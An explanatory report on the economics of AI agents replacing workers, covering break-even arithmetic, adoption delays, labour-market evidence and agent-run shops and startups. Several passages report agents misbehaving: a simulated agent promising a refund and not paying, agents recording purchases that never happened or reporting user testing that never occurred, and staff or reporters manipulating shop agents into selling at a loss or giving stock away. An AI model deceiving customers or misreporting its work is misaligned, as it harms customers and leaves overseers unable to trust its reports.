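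In the bookkeeping example, a person using AI would need 6.2 hours instead of 8 and cost $370. This raises the agent's break-even acceptance rate only from 17 to 22 percent. Higher standards make a bigger difference. If clients come to expect the quality of an expert using AI, and the agent's acceptance rate halves as a result, the agent breaks even only if its acceptance rate under the old standard was at least 43 percent.

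If clients accept an agent's work 62.5 percent of the time under their old standards, a bookkeeping practice can just run mostly on agents. It then costs 46 percent less than a practice with unaided bookkeepers. Compared with a practice whose bookkeepers use AI, it saves 41 percent if clients keep their old standards, but only about 10 percent if they adopt the new ones. Under the new standards, its people also work 85 percent as many hours as the bookkeepers who use AI, so it no longer runs mostly on agents.

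The halved success rate comes from a single model. An AI judge made the comparisons, and it agreed with human experts in only 23 of the 32 cases where both assessed GLM 5.2's work. A stronger model's success rate might fall less, but human competitors could use that model too. Cheaper computing also helps both kinds of firm, so a mostly-agent firm can keep an advantage only by needing fewer human hours for work of the same quality.

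It may also be able to charge more for speed, since some clients would pay extra for accounts that arrive the same morning. When GLM 5.2 did match an expert who used AI, it finished in about 84 percent less time on average.

Agents can also do work that nobody would pay a person to do. Suppose a detailed monthly cash forecast is worth $200 to a small contractor but would take a bookkeeper eight hours and cost $480, so the contractor does without it. With an agent, each attempt costs $80 in computing and review, and the bookkeeping firm can drop a failed forecast instead of redoing it. The service is then worth more than it costs if the agent succeeds more than 40 percent of the time. A mostly-agent firm could grow by doing such work without replacing anyone.

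### Which assumptions matter most?

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The starting point is still an eight-hour task at $60 an hour, with $20 of computing and an hour of review.

| Change | Agent pays above | Agents do most of the work above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 62.5% |
| Computing becomes 13 times cheaper | 13% | 62.5% |
| Computing costs $150 | 44% | 62.5% |
| Wage is about $24 an hour | 23% | 62.5% |
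| Review takes 15 minutes | 7% | 53% |
| Review takes 2 hours | 29% | 75% |
| Missed mistakes cost $50 a task | 27% | 62.5% |
| Competitors use AI and work 23% faster | 22% | 66% |
| A rejected draft halves the work of redoing the task | Any rate | 25% |
| A rejected draft adds a quarter to that work | 33% | 70% |

Whether the agent saves money depends most on how much time a rejected draft saves the bookkeeper. If the bookkeeper can correct a flawed set of accounts in four hours instead of starting again, the agent saves money even if its work never passes review, but then it is only assisting the bookkeeper, not replacing them. Correcting a draft can also take longer than starting from the original receipts, for example if the bookkeeper has to find out why the agent put half the expenses in the wrong category.

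Review time comes next because it affects both thresholds and nobody knows how quickly it will fall. Better agents might speed up review by leaving fewer mistakes to correct, or slow it down because the remaining mistakes would be rarer and harder to spot.

The price of computing matters most when the task needs an expensive model and the worker's wage is low. American bookkeeping clerks earn a median of about $24 an hour. An agent that costs $150 to run on a task that takes a clerk eight hours would have to succeed about 90 percent of the time to pay for itself. If the price of that level of ability then fell 13-fold within a year, the threshold would drop to around 18 percent. For low-paid remote work, falling prices could therefore make agents worth buying even if they didn't improve at all.

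## How quickly do organizations hand work to agents?

Most organizations now use AI, but few had handed much work to agents as of the latest surveys. The break-even arithmetic estimates when an agent would save an employer money, but the employer may not switch that soon. A building contractor might keep a human bookkeeper for years after an agent became cheaper, because the bookkeeper has the passwords, the accountant trusts the bookkeeper's figures and nobody has time to change the arrangement. Some skeptics think delays like this matter more than how capable agents become.

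### The case that institutions set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades. New methods such as language models have to be turned into products, people have to start using those products, and organizations and laws have to adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a better model speeds up only part of the process.

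The argument doesn't assume that AI progress will stall. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor told readers drawn to their work by disappointment with GPT-5 that they might have misunderstood it. They wrote that a weak model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and that a breakthrough should not make anyone less so. Rapid change in workplaces could therefore refute their view, but rising benchmark scores could not. When the *AI 2027* forecasters asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be "pretty much like the world in 2025". They also conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

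In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a new research organization. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the pace will depend more on human and organizational change. They also criticize people who treat existing institutions as fixed. If AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, for example, they would ask how to make trials faster. But if people can remove bottlenecks, the delay depends partly on how hard they try, which makes "decades" a less certain forecast.

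### What delays an employer?

One delay comes from the work surrounding the task that an agent takes over. Suppose an accounting firm takes ten days to close a client's monthly accounts, spending two days entering and checking figures and eight waiting for invoices and answers. An agent that entered and checked the figures instantly would shorten the process by only 20 percent. To gain more, the firm would have to change how suppliers send invoices and how clients answer questions. Narayanan and Kapoor report that such bottlenecks are common, because earlier software has already sped up many of the steps that AI is good at.

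The agent also needs access to the bank account, the payroll system and years of email. Old software may have no safe way to give an agent access, and an agent with permission to pay suppliers can pay the wrong one. A cautious employer might give the agent read-only access to everything, but then a person has to enter its work.

Liability and regulation can keep people involved even when the agent does good work. If an agent files a tax return late, the client will want compensation from the practice, whatever the AI company has promised in its contract. Only a licensed accountant can sign an audit opinion, and an accountant who is answerable for the result will want to check the work. Doctors face similar constraints from malpractice law and professional codes. A majority of American doctors in one survey used AI, but that included using it to transcribe their notes. The share who asked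 a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024, according to the same guide.

Staff may resist too. The people who could best teach an agent a firm's unwritten habits are often the ones it would replace, and they can withhold help without anyone noticing. Managers may also be reluctant to shrink their own departments.

Trust in an agent takes time because it depends on a track record. Showing a failure rate below 1 percent, for example, takes about 300 straight successes. An accounting practice with 200 clients prepares 300 sets of monthly accounts in six weeks, but a contractor who prepares only one set a month would need 25 years. The contractor will have to rely on other people's experience with the agent, much as employers rely on a new bookkeeper's references. A new version of the model may also behave differently from the one with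 the track record.

Some of these delays are easier to predict than others. Individuals learn new tools slowly but fairly steadily, whereas changes that require many parties to agree can stall indefinitely. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

### Factories and electric motors

The usual historical comparison is with the electrification of American factories. The economist Paul David used it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why companies were spending heavily on computers while productivity statistics showed almost no benefit.

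A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. When owners switched to electricity, many at first replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the same layout, as *The Productivity Paradox* describes. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-story buildings.

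Electric motors appeared in factories in the late 1880s and supplied about 5 percent of factory power in 1900 and about 50 percent in 1920, according to You On AI Field Guide's *The Electric Motor Transition*. Productivity gains did not show up in the statistics until after 1915, and the largest came in the 1920s. Manufacturing productivity growth accelerated by about five percentage points a year in that decade, and David estimated that the spread of motors accounted for about half of the acceleration. The gains from steam took even longer, coming only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine, according to findings by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts reported by the IMF (2025).

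The economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, who have studied the same paradox in modern technology, call the usual pattern a productivity J-curve. Suppose the employees of a bookkeeping practice spend one day a week for a year writing down procedures and learning to supervise agents. They finish 20 percent fewer accounts, so the practice's measured productivity falls by 20 percent. The new procedures are a valuable investment, but the statistics don't count them as output. Later the practice produces more with the same staff, and its measured productivity rises steeply. The economists estimated that counting the hidden investments that accompany computers and software would have made American productivity 15.9 percent higher than the official figure by the end of 2017.

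American manufacturers that adopted earlier kinds of AI also performed worse on average before they improved, and the size of the early loss varied with the firm's age and strategy. Because of this J-curve, an employer who sees no savings after six months of using agents can't easily tell whether the savings will come later or not at all.

The factory comparison supports the idea that reorganization delays the gains, but it is weaker evidence that the delay will last thirty years. Owners had good reason to keep a working steam-powered factory because replacing the building was expensive. A bookkeeping practice can start using an agent on its existing computers the same day. It would still have to replace procedures, contracts and habits, which can be hard but doesn't take decades.

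### Could agents avoid the delay?

The best answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a drop-in worker would, by definition, not require an organization to redesign its work. Employers already give new hires an account, a manager and a list of duties within weeks. Unlike an electric motor, the agent could also help with its own adoption. It could read the old procedures, write software to connect two databases and explain to staff what it had changed.

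New firms have a second advantage because they have no old procedures to replace or staff to lay off. Owners building new factories during electrification had a similar advantage, since they could design them around electric motors from the start.

Competition could then pressure established firms. If a practice run mostly by agents offers the same accounts for much less, its rivals will lose clients whether or not they are ready to reorganize. How quickly this happens depends on how fast the new firms grow. If they start with 0.1 percent of the market, they will need nine years to reach half of it by doubling their share every year, or less than six by tripling it. Established firms might copy them well before then.

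People also disagree about whether AI progress itself has to wait for adoption. *Lab vs. Life*, an article in the newsletter Second Thoughts, reads the original essay as claiming that each round of progress must wait until the previous one is widely deployed, because AI needs feedback from real use. It also gives the opposing argument that an AI extremely good at coding might develop general skills that let it master other work with little feedback. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, also objects that a gradual start doesn't make AI an ordinary technology.

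These are good reasons to expect a shorter delay than with electricity, but some delay would remain. A drop-in worker would solve the redesign problem and much of the access problem. It would not by itself change who may sign an audit or who pays for a mistake, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better technical design can't overcome such limits. The limits are fairly weak in bookkeeping, which usually requires no license, and much stronger in medicine.

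Slow adoption of today's agents is only weak evidence about how quickly employers would hire a true drop-in worker, since nobody sells one yet. It is stronger evidence about the agents companies can buy now, many of which still require buyers to redesign their work.

### How fast have employers adopted AI?

Adoption looks very fast or very slow depending on what one counts. Most of the figures in the table come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which takes its data on organizations from a McKinsey survey. The estimate of working hours comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference. The last figure is Anthropic's own.

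| What it counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations that use AI in at least one business function | 88% | 2025 |
| People who use generative AI, three years after its mass-market launch | About 53% | 2025 |
| Organizations that use agents at scale in a given function | Under 10% in nearly every function | 2025 |
| Technology companies that use agents at scale in software engineering | 24% | 2025 |
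| American working hours in which people use generative AI | 0.5–3.5% | 2024 |
| Anthropic's AI research and development work led by its Claude models | More than 26% | August 2026 |

The 53 percent figure is well above adoption of personal computers and the internet at the same stage, but it counts anyone who uses the technology at all. Even that count is uncertain, since Microsoft's estimate of American use in the Stanford HAI report is 28.3 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such figures mostly measure how many people have access to a product. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

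The figures for agents are more relevant, and they support the skeptics. Even in the functions where agents were most common, such as IT, about two-thirds or more of respondents reported no use of them. But the survey dates from 2025, when agents could finish far less work than they can now. Many employers may have correctly judged that agents weren't good enough yet and decided to wait.

Anthropic reports that the share of its work led by Claude rose more than 26-fold in six months, which shows how fast an organization can hand work to agents when it faces few obstacles. Anthropic has exceptional advantages because it makes the agent, its staff know how to instruct it, and the work is largely code that a computer can test. The figure doesn't show that Claude did the work unaided. Still, such a fast increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that organizations always need years to reorganize.

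Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reviews adoption surveys and finds that self-reported use of AI has generally risen, but some recent surveys show a decline in use at work.

### What has happened to jobs?

Overall, employment is growing in the occupations where AI is most useful, which suggests that employers aren't replacing many people with agents. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows 25,000 American firms, which had 4.6 million employees with known occupations in November 2022. Since then, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI has grown by 1.1 percent a year, compared with 2 percent in the least exposed fifth.

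Young workers have done much worse. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records from ADP and first reported a relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. By the time of their August 2026 update, employment in this group was about 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, according to Quasa's *AI's 19% Entry-Level Employment Gap, Explained* (2026).

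The 19 percent figure is a gap between young workers in more and less exposed occupations, not the share who lost their jobs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that their employment was shrinking by 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and growing by 2 percent a year in the least exposed. Between November 2022 and April 2026, those rates would add up to a fall of about 12 percent and a rise of about 7 percent. That makes a gap of about 18 percent, more than a third of which comes from growth in the least exposed occupations. Workers of this age held only 7.4 percent of the jobs in the sample. Even if all of them had worked in exposed occupations, a 19 percent gap would amount to just 1.4 percent of total employment, which helps explain why the overall figures show so little.

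Several findings suggest that AI is a cause of the declines in employment. The declines are larger in occupations where people tend to delegate whole tasks to AI, while use of AI as a collaborator shows no clear link with employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern after excluding technology firms and occupations that people can do from home. When they compared workers within the same firms, so that a company's general troubles could not explain the difference, they still found a relative decline of 16 percent in the 2025 version of their paper.

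Other evidence weakens that conclusion. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, lists the updated study's caveats. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and part of it began before generative AI was widespread. It is also larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys. When the researchers account for each firm's overall hiring, the results now depend more on the choice of statistical model.

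The same article reports that the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Most of the gap had opened before agents could do much paid work, since the best agent successfully completed only 2.5 percent of Remote Labor Index projects in October 2025. If AI caused most of the gap, a more likely reason than agents is that experienced employees used chatbots and coding assistants to do work they would once have given to a junior. Some employers may also have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve.

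Research from other countries is just as hard to interpret. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. AI may be replacing beginners, or cautious employers may be keeping their existing staff and offering newcomers temporary contracts. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada fell even in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests a common cause, such as a weaker economy, although AI could still have added to the fall in some occupations.

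In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found an age pattern like the American one, but changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler found that exposure to remote work could explain the decline in junior hiring, a finding that conflicts with the Stanford result for jobs people can't do from home. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites both studies, along with American research that found junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't.

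Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, even when they counted those who wanted a job but had stopped looking. But unemployment can stay flat while occupations exposed to AI shrink, if graduates take other jobs or go back to college.

In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 percent credited AI with a promotion, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Such a survey can't count jobs that employers never advertised, and workers don't always know why an employer let them go.

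The evidence therefore fits a modest effect of AI on entry-level hiring and rules out mass replacement so far. Larger cuts may be coming. A third of the organizations in the Stanford HAI report expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, and in nearly every function the expected cuts were larger than those already made.

### Companies that replaced staff

Some of the clearest cases are in customer service, which suits agents because requests are short, many are alike, and customers can ask for a person when the agent fails. Company announcements can mislead, though, because an executive may prefer to credit AI for job cuts than to admit that the company hired too many people.

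In September 2025 Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, said that agents had let it reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells these agents, so it has a commercial interest in promoting them. It also moved some of the support employees to other jobs, so fewer people left the company than the figures suggest.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time human agents. Its workforce fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, largely because it didn't replace people who left. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting customer service staff again so that customers could always reach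 a person.

Klarna kept using its AI assistant after it started rehiring, though many commentators took the rehiring as proof that the experiment had failed. By November 2025, the company estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, more than before the rehiring began. Klarna had found that it still needed people for some of the work, while the AI continued to take over more of the rest.

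Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a smaller but clearer mistake. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The employees' union said calls were increasing and managers were offering overtime to handle them. In August the bank apologized, admitted it had misjudged how many people it needed, and let the employees keep their jobs.

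## What has happened when agents were given a business to run?

AI agents have kept small shops running for months, but none of the best-known trials has shown a profit after paying for the time of the people who helped. Some very small companies report large revenues, but this is weaker evidence because a company can earn a lot per employee without agents doing the work.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

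In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, put an agent called Claudius in charge of a self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with an iPad for checkout. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, with a warning that Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, take notes, set prices and chat with customers. The first phase lasted about a month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. Employees talked Claudius into selling them novelty cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, at a substantial loss.

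For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser and a constant view of each item's cost. It also added machines in New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, although the business still couldn't reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

Anthropic says that making Claudius follow procedures was among the changes that helped most. Claudius had been quoting low prices and optimistic delivery times on the spot, so Anthropic made it research both before answering. Its quotes then had higher prices and longer waits, but they were realistic. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that Anthropic introduced the new model, tools and instructions together, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed.

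Adding a manager helped less. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, set sales targets and ruled on discounts. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the shop started making money despite Cash. Cash and Claudius used the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots, which is a problem for any firm that plans to have agents supervise agents. Cash also made an arithmetic error in a message about the quarter's goals. It subtracted sales of $2,649.20 from a target of $15,000 and got $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

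Anthropic says that the agents needed "a great deal of human support" but doesn't say how many hours this took. People delivered the goods, stocked the shelves, checked every purchase and rescued the agents from bad deals. The business could not have paid for much of this help. If it had met its quarterly target of $15,000 at Cash's minimum margin of 50 percent, it would have had $7,500 left after buying its stock. At $30 an hour, that would pay for about 19 hours of help a week, with nothing left for computing.

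People stopped the agents from making some serious mistakes. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a lot of onions in January at a price set in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

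Ordinary customers might try less hard to trick the agents than Anthropic's staff did, but a business that deals with the public will meet some people who try hard. When Anthropic and Andon Labs put a machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Agents had become harder to fool by the following summer. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked an Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. One sent a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior colleagues, and the agent rejected it. The agent had more trouble with the number of requests. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything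 the night before the event. A bookkeeping practice with 200 clients would face a similar rush at the end of every month, and a false record of a payment would do more harm there than a late delivery of conference supplies.

### A simulated year and a three-year lease

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine by emailing suppliers, setting prices and restocking. In the second version, the model starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, but Andon Labs had estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000.

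The simulation is useful for comparing models because every model faces the same market, but it is a poor guide to whether a real business would survive. For example, Opus 4.6 raised its balance partly by promising a customer a refund and then not paying it, which in a real shop could lead to complaints and lost business.

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved to a real shop. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna, which uses Claude, $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Luna chose the products and prices for the shop, Andon Market, and hired two full-time employees. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna predicted that the shop would turn a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely.

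The founders were right. By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of the AI, according to an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot. The reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. At that rate of loss, the money will run out in the spring of 2027, about two years before the lease ends.

The full loss may be larger. Andon Labs formally employs the two shop workers and guarantees their pay. Two full-time employees at an assumed $20 an hour would cost about $35,000 over five months. If Luna's budget doesn't cover their wages, the full loss is almost twice as large. Andon Labs' researchers also spend time on the shop, and Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* lists a team of eight.

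People do most of the work at Andon Market, so it is not a firm staffed mostly by agents, though its AI agent, Luna, has taken over much of a manager's job. Luna tracks deliveries and writes to suppliers while the employees look after the shop. One of them, Felix Carson, told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store." He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor, and Luna has repeatedly asked him to pick up a loose coaster that is actually an electrical cover. But he also called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

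The trial is also a weak test of whether an agent can run a shop profitably. Nobody gave a human manager the same money and a similar lease for comparison, though Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes the trial as a controlled experiment. New boutiques often lose money at first. According to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*, the company's main customers are AI companies that want to know how well their models work alone, so it may not need the shop to make a profit. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, thinks the shop has no clear purpose except to market Andon Labs.

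Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on similar terms. Business boomed, according to a May headline on PYMNTS's *Andon Labs*, and Lichtenberg reports that the café passed an inspection by the Swedish labor authorities. Early sales are a poor guide to later ones, however. Luna, 13 days after it started, reported growing revenue in its post *On Running a Real Business* but predicted that novelty would bring people in only once.

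Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that he doubts people could do much better than the agent that now runs Anthropic's vending machine. He has an obvious interest in that claim, but he also said that agents do better at simpler businesses, and that the café and the shop are messier because they involve contractors, baristas and city officials.

### Companies with only agents on the staff

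An office business should suit agents better than a shop because it has no physical stock to handle. In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff tried running one, a startup called HurumoAI whose executives and employees were all AI agents. Each agent had email, a phone line and a document that served as its memory. Ratliff wrote in Wired that November that the agent acting as chief technology officer had phoned him to report on user testing that never happened.

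Ratliff's agents did nothing until a message prompted them, and then they had trouble stopping. When he joked about a company retreat, they exchanged more than 150 messages about it and used up the $30 of credit he had bought to run them. Ratliff and a computer science student got useful meetings out of the agents by limiting how many times each could speak. After three months the company had a working prototype of an app that wastes time on the internet on its user's behalf. But Ratliff and the student had to keep the agents on track to get that far, and the company still had a long way to go from a prototype to a profitable business.

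Today's agents can work alone for much longer than those 2025 agents, but they still have trouble starting work unprompted. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports this weakness at Andon Market.

Several companies now sell software for running a business with agents. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, an agent meant to "run any company fully autonomously", with access to email, banking and a phone. It is a research preview with a waiting list, and Andon Labs presents it as a way to run many more experiments than the company could alone. Y Combinator's *Pazi* describes a platform for "autonomous companies" where the user creates an agent for each position, sets its goals and oversees its progress. In Pancake, a similar service for solo founders, agents refer decisions to the founder.

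A founder who uses Pazi or Pancake is still the manager. Pancake charges $49 a month and says the total bill, including a customer database and an email tool, is under $150. The $49 might buy only about an hour of Fable 5, so either the agents use much cheaper models, they do fairly little, or the customer pays separately for more computing. These descriptions are advertising and don't show that any customer's company makes money.

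### Startups with smaller staffs

The best evidence on new firms built around AI comes from Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*. They studied startups that went through Y Combinator, an investment and training program, between 2020 and 2024, along with a larger set of American startups backed by venture capital. Compared with other startups of the same age and industry, the AI startups in the Y Combinator group had 25 percent fewer employees, but investors valued them about as highly. They also had a larger share of engineers, about 15 percent lower shares of managers and entry-level staff, and hierarchies half a level flatter.

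Only 990 of the 2,891 startups in the study's Y Combinator group described themselves as AI startups, according to Buteau in *The rise of the AI-native firm*, though news reports about the study often mention the total of about 2,900. HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that the AI startups had about 13 employees on average and the others had 42. That is almost 70 percent fewer, but the difference shrinks to 25 percent when Kim and Koning compare firms of the same age and industry. In the larger set, the difference was only 12 percent.

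The study's staffing figures also date from January 2025, when agents could finish very little paid work on their own, so they can't have been doing most of the work at these firms. Kim and Koning's explanation doesn't depend on agents doing that much of the work. The researchers distinguish between firms whose staff use AI tools and firms that build AI into what they sell. AI startups were 2.6 times as likely to mention tools such as coding assistants in their job advertisements, but mentioning them didn't predict a smaller staff. Firms with AI built into the product had roughly ten fewer employees than comparable firms.

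Gamma, which sells software that makes presentations, is one of their examples. Its customers type a request and revise the result themselves, so about 30 employees can serve millions of users. Whether AI replaced anyone at Gamma depends on the comparison. A design agency needs a designer for every client's slides and would need a vast staff to serve millions of clients, but the makers of ordinary presentation software never employed a designer for each set of slides. Gamma's customers also do some of the work an agency would do, since they check and correct their own slides.

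Investors' valuations can't show that the smaller firms produce more, because they reflect investors' expectations. In the larger set, the AI startups' valuations were 76 percent higher per employee. Having 12 percent fewer employees at the same total valuation would have raised that figure by only about 14 percent, so most of the difference seems to come from investors valuing AI companies more highly. Kim and Koning also caution that their results are correlations, and founders may call their company an AI startup because investors like the label.

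Even in new firms, founders have to work out what agents should do, and many evidently miss good opportunities. *Mapping AI into Production* reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, in which those that learned how other firms had reorganized their work around AI found 44 percent more uses for it than the rest.

Research described in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* finds that people are founding more startups but each needs fewer workers, so overall employment is unchanged.

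### What revenue per employee leaves out

Startups increasingly judge themselves by annual revenue per full-time employee, according to Vereckey's *Why AI-driven enterprises are the future of entrepreneurship*. This figure is simple to calculate but can easily be misread. For example, Microsoft's *What can AI-native startups teach the rest of us* mentions an AI staffing firm with one employee that was on track for $2 million in its first year. Microsoft sells AI, and the article is part of a series encouraging other companies to follow such firms.

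A staffing firm is a particularly doubtful example because such firms often bill the client for a worker's time and pass most of the money on to the worker. If this one paid out $1.6 million of its $2 million in revenue at $80,000 a person, 20 people did the work that clients paid for, and none of them counted as an employee. The table compares it with two other imaginary firms with the same revenue and one employee each.

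| Firm | Revenue | Paid to contractors and suppliers | Paid for computing | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing firm | $2 million | $1.6 million | $10,000 | $390,000 |
| App that resells an AI model | $2 million | $100,000 | $1.7 million | $200,000 |
| Bookkeeping practice run by agents | $2 million | $50,000 | $150,000 | $1.8 million |

All three have revenue of $2 million per employee, but only the bookkeeping practice uses agents to do work that its own staff would otherwise do. The app pays most of its revenue to the company that made the model. If investors are covering its losses, the app could even sell AI for less than it pays for it and still have the same revenue per employee.

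Many internet businesses needed few employees long before AI agents existed. WhatsApp had about 55 employees and some 450 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it for $19 billion in 2014. Once a messaging app works, another user costs almost nothing to serve. A small AI company with millions of users may be small for the same reason.

A so-called one-person company may have other employees. Maor Shlomo was the sole owner of Base44, which turns plain-language descriptions into working apps, when he sold it to the website company Wix for $80 million in June 2025. The company was about six months old and had eight employees, TechCrunch reported, although many people took it as proof that one person with AI could build a valuable company. In May it had made a profit of $189,000 after paying for the AI models it used. Soon after the sale, the security company Wiz found a flaw that could have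 let outsiders into customers' private apps, and Wix fixed it within a day. Eight employees is still remarkably few, but customers were paying for AI that builds apps, so Base44's success shows little about whether agents could run a company.

The firms that attract attention are the ones that succeeded. Suppose 10,000 people each try to build a company with agents, and ten reach $5 million in revenue. Those ten might all appear in the news, but if the others earned nothing, the average revenue would be $5,000. Someone deciding whether to start a mostly-agent firm needs to know how the others did too.

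Companies' own estimates of how much work AI does are more direct evidence, but they are hard to check. McKinsey's *The seven operating truths of AI-native companies* describes a 20-person agricultural technology firm that has stopped hiring because language models handle more than half of the tasks in nearly every part of the business. That doesn't mean AI does most of the work, because tasks differ in length. If AI does 60 five-minute tasks and people do 40 two-hour ones, AI has done 60 percent of the tasks but about 6 percent of the work. The firm may also be counting tasks that employees do with a chatbot's help.

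Some companies have cut too many staff and then hired again. According to The Star's *Built to stay small* (2025), the email app maker Shortwave went from 15 employees to six after parting with people who didn't use AI well enough, but its founder planned to add a few back.

### Which work did people keep or take back?

In the shop trials, agents have handled the correspondence and much of the record-keeping for months. They find suppliers, quote prices, track deliveries and answer customers. Agents with a narrow job did best. In Project Vend, an agent called Clothius designed custom T-shirts and other merchandise, many of which made a decent profit. Anthropic partly credits the clear division of work between Clothius and Claudius.

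In Project Vend, Claudius could not pay for anything itself, so people kept control of spending. Luna, by contrast, has a company credit card and soon ordered far too much stock, including the candles in the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Having a person check each purchase takes time, but it would probably have cost less than the extra candles did.

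Agents now handle much of the hiring, but people still take part in firing. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and chose whom to hire. In August it recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written a policy on lateness but forgotten it, and somebody had to remind it. Andon Labs' staff then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The SFGate reporter found that people still had to approve Luna's decisions, although Petersson describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers.

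An agent can also keep a task that it does badly. To buy a drink at Andon Market, a customer has to pick up a telephone and ask Luna rather than the employee behind the counter. When the SFGate reporter asked for an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna replied that it didn't sell lollipops. An ordinary shop owner would soon have given this job back to the employee, but Andon Labs has reason to leave it with the agent because the company wants to see what happens. So even if an agent does a job for a long time in an experiment, that is weak evidence that a business would want it to.

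### What the trials haven't shown

None of these trials has shown that a business run by agents can cover its full costs for a year, and none has compared such a business with one run by people with the same money and AI tools. That comparison matters because a business can fail for reasons unrelated to its manager, such as a bad location or a product few people want.

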